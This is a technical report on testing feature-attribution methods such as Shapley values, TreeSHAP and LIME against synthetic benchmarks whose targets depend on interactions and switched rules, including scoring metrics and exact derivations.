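# Testing whether feature attribution finds the right variables when the target depends on interactions

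## What feature attribution does and why interactions make it hard to check

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's prediction by giving each input variable a score for its part in that prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the result as a list of numbers that divides credit or blame among the inputs. Lenders in the United States, for instance, must tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision, and *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) presents attribution scores as a way to find them. To test whether such scores are right, researchers run the methods on synthetic data. Because they write the formula that generates the data, they know which variables matter and can check whether those variables get the top scores. This check is hardest when variables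 matter only in combination.

Suppose a clinic sees four equally common kinds of patient and gives each a risk score.

| Patient | Fever | Cough | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | 10 |
| B | no | yes | 30 |
| C | yes | no | 50 |
| D | yes | yes | 70 |

Fever and cough are the variables, and the risk score is the target, the quantity that a model learns to predict. A model trained on these records predicts 70 for patient D, and D's doctor wants to know why. The average patient scores 40, so the question is how to divide the extra 30 points between the fever and the cough.

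A decision tree could make this prediction through a chain of yes-or-no splits (fever or not, then cough or not) that ends in a leaf holding a number. In practice people usually combine many trees. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) describes a widely used system of this type, whose prediction is the sum of the outputs of all its trees. Training adds one tree at a time, and each new tree reduces the error that the earlier ones left. To grow a tree, the algorithm starts from a single leaf and chooses the candidate split that would lower the error most, without considering the splits that could follow it.

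A doctor can follow one small decision tree by eye, but not the sum of a thousand. Post-hoc attribution is appealing for such models because it gives each variable a score, computed after training, that is meant to measure how much the variable contributed to a prediction.

### Shapley values

The most common scores come from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in the early 1950s for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the players. In attribution the variables are the players and the prediction is the proceeds. Someone reveals the variables one at a time, notes how much the prediction moves at each step, and averages over every possible order. For a model with $M$ variables, forming the set $N$, the Shapley value of variable $i$ is

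$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $S$ runs over all groups of variables that leave out $i$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The value function $v(S)$ defines what counts as the model's prediction when only the variables in $S$ are known.

With two variables there are only two orders, so the formula shrinks to

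$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr].$$

The clinic's table follows an additive rule that starts at 10 points and adds 40 for fever and 20 for cough. Let $v(S)$ be the average score when only the variables in $S$ are known. For patient D, knowing nothing gives 40, knowing the fever gives 60 (the average of 50 and 70), knowing the cough gives 50, and knowing both gives 70. The attribution is $\tfrac{1}{2}(60-40)+\tfrac{1}{2}(70-50)=20$ points for fever and $\tfrac{1}{2}(50-40)+\tfrac{1}{2}(70-60)=10$ for cough, which add up to the 30-point difference between D's score and the average. Fever adds 20 points whether it is revealed before or after cough, because its effect on the score doesn't depend on cough.

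Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several attribution methods under this scheme and named the resulting scores SHAP values. For a linear model with independent inputs, they give the closed form $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, the weight times the input's difference from its mean, which reproduces the 20 and the 10. They also proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one term per variable, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the terms add up to the prediction, an absent variable gets a score of zero, and a variable's score never falls when the model changes so that the variable's contribution grows or stays the same. The theorem takes the value function as given, however, and researchers disagree about which one to choose.

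### What a model predicts when variables are missing

A trained model needs all its inputs, so "the prediction from fever alone" has no meaning until someone says how to fill in the cough. The marginal value function keeps the row's own values for the variables in $S$ and fills in the others from the data at large, whatever the rows they come from look like:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

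The conditional value function draws the missing values only from cases that agree with the row on $S$:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Many papers call the marginal version interventional and the conditional version observational. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the variables are independent of each other.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the difference with a model that returns its first input, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In the data, $x_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and $x_2$ is always a copy of it. For the row (1, 1), the prediction is 0.5 above average. The marginal version attributes all 0.5 to $x_1$. The conditional version attributes 0.25 to each input, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, even though the model doesn't use $x_2$. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the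 marginal version is right because it describes what happens when someone sets the model's inputs by hand.

The marginal version has a drawback too. Filling in values from unrelated rows can produce combinations that never occur, and the score then depends on how the model behaves where it had no data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between the two versions depends on the purpose. The marginal version suits someone who wants to know what a particular model does, while the conditional version suits someone who wants to use the model to learn about the world.

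Both versions are slow to compute directly, because the number of groups $S$ doubles with every added variable. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, avoided this problem for trees with TreeSHAP. Their algorithm sends all the groups down a tree together and tracks what proportion of each group size reaches each leaf. Its running time grows with the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with each variable. They report explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, over 100 variables, in 0.08 seconds.

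The original TreeSHAP uses a third value function, the path-dependent one. At a split on a known variable, the calculation follows the row's own branch. At a split on an unknown variable, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way. Lundberg and colleagues meant this as an estimate of the conditional value function, but Filom and colleagues show that in general it matches neither the conditional nor the marginal one, even with very large datasets. They also construct two trees that compute the same function but for which TreeSHAP ranks the variables differently.

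A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the score is 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else, and that 40% of patients have both symptoms, 40% have neither, and 10% have each one alone. The average score is 32, which leaves 48 points to divide for a patient with both. The marginal and conditional versions of the rule treat the symptoms alike and give 24 points to each. The path-dependent version gives a different result for a tree that splits on fever first. When only fever is known, the calculation follows the fever branch, where 80% of patients cough, and returns 64. When only cough is known, it averages over the fever split, where half the patients go each way, and returns 40. Fever ends up with 36 points and cough with 12. A tree that splits on cough first makes the same predictions but gives 12 points to fever and 36 to cough.

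The problem goes away when the variables are independent. Filom and colleagues note that the path-dependent value function then reduces to the marginal one, so all three versions agree, up to sampling error, on a benchmark that draws its variables independently.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) added an option that enforces independence between variables. This option, now known as interventional TreeSHAP, estimates the marginal version by filling in missing values from a background dataset that the user supplies. The path-dependent version is still the most widely used, according to *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026). The SHAP software package's current documentation gives the default setting as "auto". The interventional version requires background data, but the path-dependent version can run without it. If a paper reports "TreeSHAP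 scores" without naming the version, readers can't tell which one was computed.

According to its release notes, *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)*, XGBoost has also switched to Wettenstein and colleagues' method for computing path-dependent values. The method computes the same values faster and with less rounding error, so the switch gives no reason to discount older results.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which works on any model. LIME generates altered copies of the row, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a linear model with few variables, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the original model is highly non-linear even close to the row, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

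### Interactions

An interaction occurs when the target depends on two or more variables in a way that cannot be written as a sum of their separate effects. The clinic's first rule has no interaction, but the "both symptoms" rule does, since a cough adds 80 points if the patient has a fever and none otherwise. Lundberg, Erion and Lee use this rule as their main example, with all four kinds of patient equally common. The average is then 20, and the Shapley values for a patient with both symptoms are 30 for fever and 30 for cough. When they showed the tree to 34 people and asked them to divide the 60 points, the most common answer was an equal split.

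In the extreme case, exclusive-or, the score is 80 for a patient with exactly one of the two symptoms and 0 for a patient with both or neither. Half of the patients with a fever score 80, and so do half of those without one. The same holds for cough, so each variable alone is unrelated to the target, but the two together determine it.

A single score per variable has to divide up the effect of an interaction somehow, and afterwards nobody can tell from the scores that there was one. To show it separately, Lundberg, Erion and Lee define a SHAP interaction value for each pair. For two variables it is

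$$\Phi_{1,2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)\bigr],$$

which is half of whatever the pair adds beyond the sum of its members; the other half is $\Phi_{2,1}$. With more variables, the definition averages the same difference over all groups of the remaining ones. Subtracting a variable's interaction values from its Shapley value leaves its main effect.

The table below shows this calculation for all three rules, assuming the four kinds of patient are equally common. The middle columns show the average score given what we know about the patient.

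| Rule | Patient | Nothing | Fever | Cough | Both | Shapley values (fever, cough) | Interaction part of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | both symptoms | 40 | 60 | 50 | 70 | 20, 10 | 0 |
| Both symptoms needed | both symptoms | 20 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 30, 30 | 10 |
| Exclusive-or | fever only | 40 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 20, 20 | 20 |

Under exclusive-or, the main effects are zero, so both variables' scores come entirely from the interaction. Shapley values therefore find both variables, provided the function they explain actually is exclusive-or.

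XGBoost chooses each split by the immediate drop in error, which depends on the sum of the errors on each side. In the fever and cough example, if the starting prediction is 40 for everybody, the errors on each side sum to zero whether the first split is on fever or cough. Neither split reduces the error by itself, although splitting on fever and then cough would remove all of it. In a real sample the errors never cancel quite exactly, so chance determines the first split, which can be on an irrelevant variable.

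### Two answer keys

With real data, nobody has a list of the right variables to check the scores against. The methods also disagree with each other. Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. At least some of those explanations must mislead anyone who reads them as a list of what mattered, and nobody can tell from the data which ones.

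Researchers have tried to evaluate explanations without an outside reference by measuring properties of the explanations themselves. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that counted more than 400 such metrics, and several studies that found many of the common ones unreliable. Removing a variable from a real record and watching the prediction is also an imperfect test, because another value has to replace it and the altered record may resemble nothing the model saw in training. Synthetic data avoid both problems, because the experimenter wrote the formula and can generate a valid row for any combination of values.

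Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "ground truth". It can mean the variables in the true function, which generated the data, or the variables that the fitted model uses, whether or not it learned that function. These can differ widely. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. That attribution is correct if the ground truth is the words the model uses, but wrong if it is the words that bear on religion.

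The key based on the true function is easy to write down, but using it can count the model's mistakes as errors by the attribution method. The model's key is fairer to the method but harder to establish. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build theirs by removing one component at a time and recording how far the prediction moves. This procedure is unreliable when variables interact. Under the "both symptoms" rule, removing either symptom takes the score from 80 to 0, so the key assigns 80 points to each symptom, a total of 160 for a prediction of 80. If the rule were "either symptom is enough", removing one symptom from a patient with both would change nothing, and the key would list neither.

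### Where a mismatch can come from

When the top-scored variables differ from the ones in the formula, the attribution method is only one suspect.

The model may not have learned the formula. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues tested this in 2019 with real patient records and a simulated outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the dependence less linear, a linear model began to put weight on variables that had no part in the outcome. This happened with only moderate non-linearity, while the linear model's test accuracy still equalled that of boosted trees. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) considers an interaction that no linear model can represent, in which the target is 1 when the product of two variables exceeds a threshold. Each variable's score in a linear model depends on that variable alone, but in a tree that has learned the product it also depends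 on the other variable. The paper's proof assumes an optimal tree, which XGBoost's greedy search is not guaranteed to find.

The algorithm may have computed the attribution badly. Methods that treat the model as a black box estimate Shapley values from a sample of groups, so the estimates are noisy. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues estimate that low-noise values for their kidney-disease dataset would take almost two days of processor time, and interaction values over three years. Interventional TreeSHAP is exact for the background rows it receives, but a small background set represents the population poorly, and Filom and colleagues show that the variance of the resulting error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of rows. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME weights the altered copies by a rule of thumb, and that with the usual choices its scores are not Shapley values and need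 not add up to the prediction.

Finally, an attribution method may measure something different from what the benchmark tests. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes, picked 40 at random, and made the target the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one variable out of a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal ones did. The marginal values correctly showed which genes the Lasso had used, but the benchmark tested for the genes that produced the target. Marginal values did better on a loan-default model. When Chen and colleagues reset each applicant's top-ranked variables to their averages, the predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

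If the variables were independent, that ambiguity would disappear, but another would remain for rules in which the sign of one variable decides which of two formulas applies, and so which other variables count. A benchmark may list only the variables in the formula that applies to a given row, while a Shapley value compares that row with an average over all rows, including those that follow the other formula.

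## How test data with known variables are built and scored

Two families of synthetic data recur in tests of row-by-row attribution. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) built the first in *Learning to Explain* to test L2X, a trained selector. A trained selector is a network that learns to choose, for each row, the few variables that are enough to predict the answer. Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019) used a closely related family in *INVASE* to test their own selector, and later papers have mostly reused the *INVASE* family.

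Both families follow the same recipe. The experimenter draws the inputs independently, nearly always from a standard normal distribution, and computes a number $U$ from a few of them. The label is then 0 or 1 at random, with

$$P(Y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{U}}.$$

The two labels are equally likely when $U$ is 0. Label 1 has a 12% chance when $U$ is 2 and an 88% chance when $U$ is −2. Even someone who knows the formula can't predict every label, so a model that makes many errors may still have learned everything there is to learn.

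Chen, Song and colleagues write the probability of label 1 as proportional to $e^U$, which seems to reverse the labels. The version above appears in two later papers that reuse the data, *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking* (Uçar and Hajiramezanali, 2022) and *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026). Swapping the labels doesn't affect which variables matter.

### The four datasets of 2018

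The first family has ten inputs and four formulas.

| Dataset | $U$ | True variables |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | $x_1x_2$ | $x_1, x_2$ |
| Orange skin | $x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2+x_4^2-4$ | $x_1$ to $x_4$ |
| Nonlinear additive | $-100\sin(2x_1)+2\lvert x_2\rvert+x_3+e^{-x_4}$ | $x_1$ to $x_4$ |
| Switch | orange skin on $x_2$ to $x_5$, or nonlinear additive on $x_6$ to $x_9$ | $x_1$ and the four in the active branch |

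The exclusive-or set is a continuous version of the fever-and-cough rule. $U$ is positive when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign and negative when their signs differ. As with the two symptoms, neither variable alone is related to the label.

In the orange skin set, $U$ is zero on a sphere of radius 2 in four dimensions, with one label more common inside and the other outside. Each variable is informative by itself, because a large value in either direction raises $U$. A linear model would still miss this effect, because positive and negative values of the same size raise $U$ equally. $U$ is a sum of separate effects, so the variables do not interact on the scale of $U$, although converting $U$ to a probability introduces a mild interaction.

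The nonlinear additive set is also a sum, but its first term dominates. That term ranges from −100 to 100, and its absolute value exceeds 10 in about 94% of rows, which is more than the other three terms usually add up to. By a simple variance calculation, $x_1$ accounts for 99.9% of the variation in $U$. The answer key nevertheless counts $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ as true variables equally with $x_1$. An attribution method that gives these three scores near zero would describe the function fairly well, but it passes the test only if those scores still exceed the scores of the six irrelevant variables.

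Chen, Song and colleagues designed the switch set for row-by-row selection. A coin toss decides whether $x_1$ comes from a normal distribution centred at 3 or from one centred at −3. Rows from the first follow the orange skin formula and rows from the second follow the additive one. The variable $x_1$ appears in neither formula and matters only because it indicates which one applies. Its sign identifies the right formula in all but about one row in 740.

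The paper contradicts itself about which variables matter in this dataset. Its description of the data assigns orange skin and $x_2$ to $x_5$ to the rows centred at 3, but a later paragraph lists $x_1$ to $x_5$ as the true variables for rows centred at −3. Uçar and Hajiramezanali, who renumber the inputs so that $x_{10}$ is the switch, follow the first version. Anyone who generated the data from one version and scored against the other would mark a perfect method wrong on four of its five variables in every row.

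### Syn1 to Syn6

The second family has eleven standard normal inputs, and each basic formula uses its own variables. Ellinson and colleagues list the six datasets as follows.

| Dataset | Rows | $U$ | True variables | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | all | $x_1x_2$ | $x_1, x_2$ | 2 |
| Syn2 | all | $x_3^2+x_4^2+x_5^2+x_6^2-4$ | $x_3$ to $x_6$ | 4 |
| Syn3 | all | $-10\sin(0.2x_7)+\lvert x_8\rvert+x_9+e^{-x_{10}}-2.4$ | $x_7$ to $x_{10}$ | 4 |
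| Syn4 | $x_{11}<0$ | as Syn1 | $x_1, x_2, x_{11}$ | 3 |
| | $x_{11}\ge 0$ | as Syn2 | $x_3$ to $x_6$, $x_{11}$ | 5 |
| Syn5 | $x_{11}<0$ | as Syn1 | $x_1, x_2, x_{11}$ | 3 |
| | $x_{11}\ge 0$ | as Syn3 | $x_7$ to $x_{10}$, $x_{11}$ | 5 |
| Syn6 | $x_{11}<0$ | as Syn2 | $x_3$ to $x_6$, $x_{11}$ | 5 |
| | $x_{11}\ge 0$ | as Syn3 | $x_7$ to $x_{10}$, $x_{11}$ | 5 |

Some papers print the same formulas in other notation. *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022), for example, gives Syn1 as $\exp(x_1x_2)$, which is $e^U$ here.

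Syn4 and Syn5 are the only sets in which the number of true variables changes from row to row. This suits INVASE, which Yoon and colleagues designed to pick a different number of variables for each row. In Syn6, every row has five true variables and only which five changes, although *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* (2023) describes the number as varying there too.

The switch is harder to learn in Syn4 to Syn6 than in the 2018 data. Only 0.6% of the 2018 rows have a switch value within 0.5 of zero, so a model can put its threshold almost anywhere in that range with little error. In Syn4 to Syn6, 38% of rows fall in that range, and a tree that splits at 0.1 instead of 0 sends 4% of all rows down the wrong branch.

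Ellinson and colleagues define the goal of row-by-row selection as the smallest set of variables that predicts the label as well as all of them do. That definition includes $x_{11}$ in the correct set and excludes the variables in the inactive branch. Take a Syn4 row with $x_1=1.5$, $x_2=-0.4$, $x_3=0.3$, $x_4=1.9$, $x_5=-1.2$, $x_6=0.6$ and $x_{11}=-0.8$. Because $x_{11}$ is negative, $U$ is the product $x_1x_2=-0.6$, and label 1 has a 65% chance. Changing $x_3$ through $x_6$ does not affect that chance. If $x_{11}$ were 0.8, $U$ would instead be calculated from the squares of $x_3$ through $x_6$ and equal 1.5, and the chance would fall to 18%.

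The Syn3 formula in the table comes from the released code. Ellinson and colleagues found that the INVASE paper gives a different formula, $-10\sin(2x_7)+2\lvert x_8\rvert+x_9+e^{-x_{10}}$, and that the L2X paper and its code differ in the same way. They call the discrepancy minor and use the code's version to keep their results comparable with earlier ones.

The discrepancy seems less minor in a test of tree models. Between −3 and 3, where nearly all the data lie, $\sin(0.2x_7)$ is close to a straight line, while $\sin(2x_7)$ rises and falls several times, so a tree needs extra splits to follow it. The variables' shares of the variation in $U$ also change. By the same variance calculation as before, $x_7$ accounts for about 88% under the printed formula but 39% under the code's formula, where $x_{10}$ accounts for 47% and $x_8$ for just 4%. This makes $x_8$ the easiest true variable to miss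 under the code's formula. Syn5 and Syn6 have the same problem because they contain Syn3. Uçar and Hajiramezanali give the printed formula for the 2018 additive set, so papers that use the same benchmark name may be using different functions.

Ellinson and colleagues also built variants of the six sets. One adds 89 irrelevant inputs, for a total of 100. Another gives every pair of inputs the same correlation and varies it in steps from 0 to 0.9. A third uses credit-card customers' real bills and payments as inputs and generates only the label by formula, with age as the switch.

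A separate test uses Californian census data, and longitude determines which of three formulas applies. The printed rules cover longitudes below −121.5 and from −121 upward, leaving no formula for the strip in between. The training, validation and test sets together hold 16,036 of the 20,640 districts, so perhaps the experimenters dropped the districts in the strip. The inputs are correlated in all of these variants except the one with 100 inputs, and the choice of value function can change a Shapley score.

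### Scoring a row

An attribution method gives every variable a score, but the answer key only lists the relevant variables. To compare the two, researchers usually use top-$k$ selection, which ranks the variables by absolute score and picks the first $k$. Trained selectors such as INVASE don't need a $k$, because they give each variable a number between 0 and 1 and pick those above 0.5.

Suppose some method gave the Syn4 row above these scores, which are invented for illustration.

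| Rank | Variable | Score | True for this row? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_4$ | 0.50 | no, inactive branch |
| 2 | $x_1$ | 0.31 | yes |
| 3 | $x_2$ | 0.29 | yes |
| 4 | $x_3$ | 0.22 | no, inactive branch |
| 5 | $x_6$ | 0.17 | no, inactive branch |
| 6 | $x_{11}$ | 0.12 | yes |
| 7 | $x_5$ | 0.08 | no, inactive branch |
| 8–11 | $x_7$ to $x_{10}$ | below 0.05 | no, never used |

Let $t$ be the number of true variables in the row, $k$ the number of picks, and $h$ the number of picks that are true. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of the true variables that the method picked, and the false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of the picks that are wrong:

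$$\text{TPR}=\frac{h}{t}, \qquad \text{FDR}=\frac{k-h}{k}.$$

With $k=5$, the picks are $x_4$, $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_6$. They include two of the three true variables, so the TPR is 67%. The other three picks are wrong, so the FDR is 60%. With $k=3$, the TPR is still 67% but the FDR falls to 33%, although the attribution scores are the same.

The F1 score combines the two rates. It is the harmonic mean of the TPR and the precision, where precision is 1 minus the FDR, and it simplifies to

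$$F_1=\frac{2h}{k+t}.$$

The row gets 50% with $k=5$ and 67% with $k=3$.

Ellinson and colleagues compute each measure for each row and average it over the 10,000 test rows. They repeat the experiment 20 times with different random seeds and report the median. Because they compute F1 for each row before averaging, readers can't always calculate the reported F1 from the published TPR and FDR. For example, if one row has an F1 of 100% and another has 75% (100% TPR and 40% FDR), their average F1 is 87.5%, but calculating F1 from their average TPR and FDR gives 88.9%.

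When $k$ equals $t$ in every row, as in Syn1, Syn2, Syn3 and Syn6 with the usual settings, there is exactly one wrong pick for each missed variable. TPR and FDR then always add up to 100%, so reporting FDR as well as TPR adds no information. In Syn4 and Syn5, one can change without the other.

The FDR counts all wrong picks alike, so only the list of picked variables would show which kind of mistake a method makes. In the example row, $x_4$ belongs to the inactive branch and would have mattered if $x_{11}$ had been positive. A method that picks $x_4$ may be comparing this row with rows from the other branch, as Shapley values do. The variable $x_8$ has no effect on any Syn4 row, so picking it is an error by the model or the method.

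Chen, Song and colleagues instead used the median rank of the true variables, which needs no cut-off. In the example row, the true variables rank 2nd, 3rd and 6th, so the median is 3. The best possible value would be 2. In the 2018 data, the best value is 1.5 for exclusive-or, 2.5 for the two sets with four true variables, and 3 for the switch set. Random scores give an average median rank of 5.5.

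A good median rank on the switch set is no evidence that a method found the switch variable. Suppose a method ranks the four variables of the active branch 1st to 4th and the switch variable last, at 10th. The median of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is 3, which is a perfect score.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) measures that directly with the control-flow feature selection rate, which in Syn4 to Syn6 is the share of rows in which the method picks $x_{11}$. Ellinson and colleagues call this rate switch accuracy. The example row counts as a miss.

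Many of these papers also report AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive above a random negative, with 0.5 as chance. They use it to measure how well a model predicts the label, not recovery. AUROC can also measure recovery without a cut-off, if the true variables are treated as the positives. In the example row, a true variable ranks above a false one in 19 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.79.

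### What counts as a good score

In Syn4, a method can reach a TPR of 75% without using any information from the row. The reference lines below are calculated from the definitions, not taken from any of the papers. They assume that $k=5$, which Ellinson and colleagues use for all three switched sets, and that each branch applies to half the rows.

| Picks | Syn4 and Syn5: TPR | FDR | F1 | Syn6: TPR | FDR | F1 |
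|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking in every row | 100% | 20% | 88% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Best fixed list for all rows | 80% | 40% | 68% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Whole active branch, never the switch | 73% | 40% | 65% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Five variables at random | 45% | 64% | 40% | 45% | 55% | 45% |

Even a perfect ranking produces some false discoveries in Syn4 and Syn5. When $x_{11}$ is negative, only three variables are true, so two of the five picks must be wrong and the FDR is 40%. All five picks can be right when $x_{11}$ is positive, which brings the average FDR to 20%. Ellinson and colleagues point out that $k=5$ can overstate the FDR in these two sets.

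A random selection includes each true variable with probability 5/11, so the TPR is 45%. Each pick is correct with probability 3/11 in one branch and 5/11 in the other, which averages to 36% and gives an FDR of 64%. In Syn6 this probability is 5/11 in both branches, so the FDR is 55%.

The fixed list contains the same five variables for every row. In Syn4, $x_{11}$ adds 27 percentage points to the average TPR, because it is one of three true variables in half the rows and one of five in the rest. Each variable of the product adds 17 points, and each of the four squared variables adds 10. The best list is therefore $x_{11}$, $x_1$, $x_2$ and any two of $x_3$ to $x_6$, with an average TPR of 80%. Three of its five variables are correct in every row, so the FDR is 40%. The same reasoning applies to Syn5. In Syn6, $x_{11}$ adds 20 points and each variable in the two branches adds 10, so any list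 of $x_{11}$ and four of those variables reaches 60%.

A method meant to explain individual rows should beat the fixed list, not just random picks. Ellinson and colleagues ranked variables with a random forest, which works as a fixed list because it gives one ranking for the whole dataset. They report 67% TPR and 40% FDR for it in both Syn4 and Syn5. A list of five variables gives those scores only if it contains the switch and all four variables of the larger branch. The forest apparently left out both variables of the product, though it found them in every row of Syn1, where no other variables affected the target. In Syn6 it scored 60% TPR and 40% FDR, exactly matching the fixed-list baseline.

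A smaller $k$ changes the reference scores but doesn't remove the problem. In Syn4 and Syn5 with $k=3$, a perfect ranking has no false discoveries but reaches only 80% TPR, because three picks can't cover five variables. The best fixed list scores 60% TPR and 33% FDR. With $k=4$, a perfect ranking scores 90% TPR and 12.5% FDR, and the best fixed list scores 70% TPR and 37.5% FDR.

Papers use different values of $k$, the number of features L2X selects. *Have We Learned to Explain?* uses $k=4$ on two of its three switched tasks and $k=5$ on the third. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) uses $k=5$ on Syn4 to Syn6 but $k=1$ on Syn1. With $k=1$, L2X can select only one of the two variables in Syn1's product, so its TPR on that task cannot exceed 50%, however well it learned the rule.

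## What exact Shapley values give on a product and on a switched rule

Exact Shapley values can disagree with the answer keys of these benchmarks even when the model is learned perfectly. The derivations below apply the definition of the Shapley value to the benchmark formulas. They assume that the fitted model equals the true function $U$ and that the variables are independent, so the choice of value function makes no difference. Any remaining mismatch must come from the definition itself. Results given without a citation were calculated for this report.

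The scores below explain $U$. Tree classifiers such as XGBoost sum their trees' outputs on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities), and in these benchmarks the log-odds of label 1 are $-U$. Explaining the log-odds therefore flips the sign of every score but leaves the ranking by absolute score unchanged. Explaining the probability would give different scores.

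### A product

Take $f=x_1x_2$, where the variables have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. The average prediction is $\mu_1\mu_2$ when nothing is known, $x_1\mu_2$ when only $x_1$ is known, $\mu_1x_2$ when only $x_2$ is known, and $x_1x_2$ when both are. The two-variable Shapley formula then simplifies to

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(x_1-\mu_1)(x_2+\mu_2), \qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(x_2-\mu_2)(x_1+\mu_1).$$

In Syn1 both variables have mean zero, so neither changes the average output by itself. Whichever is added second contributes the whole product, and each is added second in half of the orders, so each gets half the product. The other nine variables get exactly zero, which means exact Shapley values find both true variables in every row. Ellinson and colleagues measured a TPR of only 64% for SHAP on Syn1, so the missing 36% must come from the fitted model or the computation.

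This result depends on averaging over orders. Lundberg and colleagues compare Shapley values with the older Saabas method, which uses only the order in which a tree's decision path reaches the variables. If a tree has learned exclusive-or and splits on $x_1$ first, that split leaves the average prediction unchanged. The Saabas method then gives all the credit to $x_2$, although the function is symmetric in the two variables.

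An equal split can still mislead. In *Shapley Sets*, Sivill and Flach (2023) consider $f=x_1+2x_2x_3$ at the row (1, 1, 1), where the variables are independent and have zero means. All three variables get a score of 1, yet a small change in $x_2$ or $x_3$ moves the prediction twice as far as the same change in $x_1$. They propose scoring interacting variables as a group, which would give 2 to the pair and 1 to $x_1$. That works well for a single product but not for Syn4, where $x_{11}$ interacts with every variable in both branches. The method would put all seven variables in one group, and the group's score wouldn't show which branch applied.

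The equal split also depends on the reference point, meaning the values that stand in for unknown variables. Sarpong and Commey explain the prediction of $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) from two reference points. With (0, 0) as the reference, each variable gets ½. With (1, 0), $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 1, because only $x_2$ differs between the reference and the row. They obtain the second result with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from the reference to the row. The Shapley formula above gives the same answer when the reference values replace the means. Sarpong and Commey regard both answers as valid, since each explains a different comparison.

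Interventional TreeSHAP averages over many reference rows, so for a product of independent variables, only their means matter. If $x_2$ had a mean of 3 instead of 0, the scores at (1, 1) would be 2 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. The benchmarks get an even split because they centre every variable at zero.

### A switch between two sums

Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, study the simplest switched rule, with independent standard normal variables:

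$$f(x)=\begin{cases}a_1x_1+a_2x_2 & \text{if } x_5\le 0,\\ a_3x_3+a_4x_4 & \text{if } x_5>0.\end{cases}$$

For a row with negative $x_5$, let $p$ be the share of all rows in the same branch as that row, and let $e_i=a_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i])$ be the effect of variable $i$ when its branch applies.

If $x_5$ is already known, learning $x_1$ moves the prediction by the full $e_1$. If $x_5$ is still unknown, the prediction is an average over both branches, and $x_1$ affects only a share $p$ of it. The switch variable comes first in half of the orders, so

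$$\phi_1=\tfrac12e_1+\tfrac12p\,e_1=\frac{1+p}{2}\,e_1.$$

The same reasoning works for $x_3$ in the inactive branch. Once $x_5$ is known, $x_3$ has no effect. Before that, it affects the remaining share $1-p$ of the average:

$$\phi_3=\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12(1-p)\,e_3=\frac{1-p}{2}\,e_3.$$

When the branches are equally likely, an active variable is credited with three quarters of its effect, and an inactive one with a quarter of the effect it would have in the other branch. Amoukou and colleagues prove that the inactive variable's score is a constant $K$ times $e_3$, but they don't work out $K$, which is half the probability of the other branch. They conclude that Shapley values are not truly local explanations.

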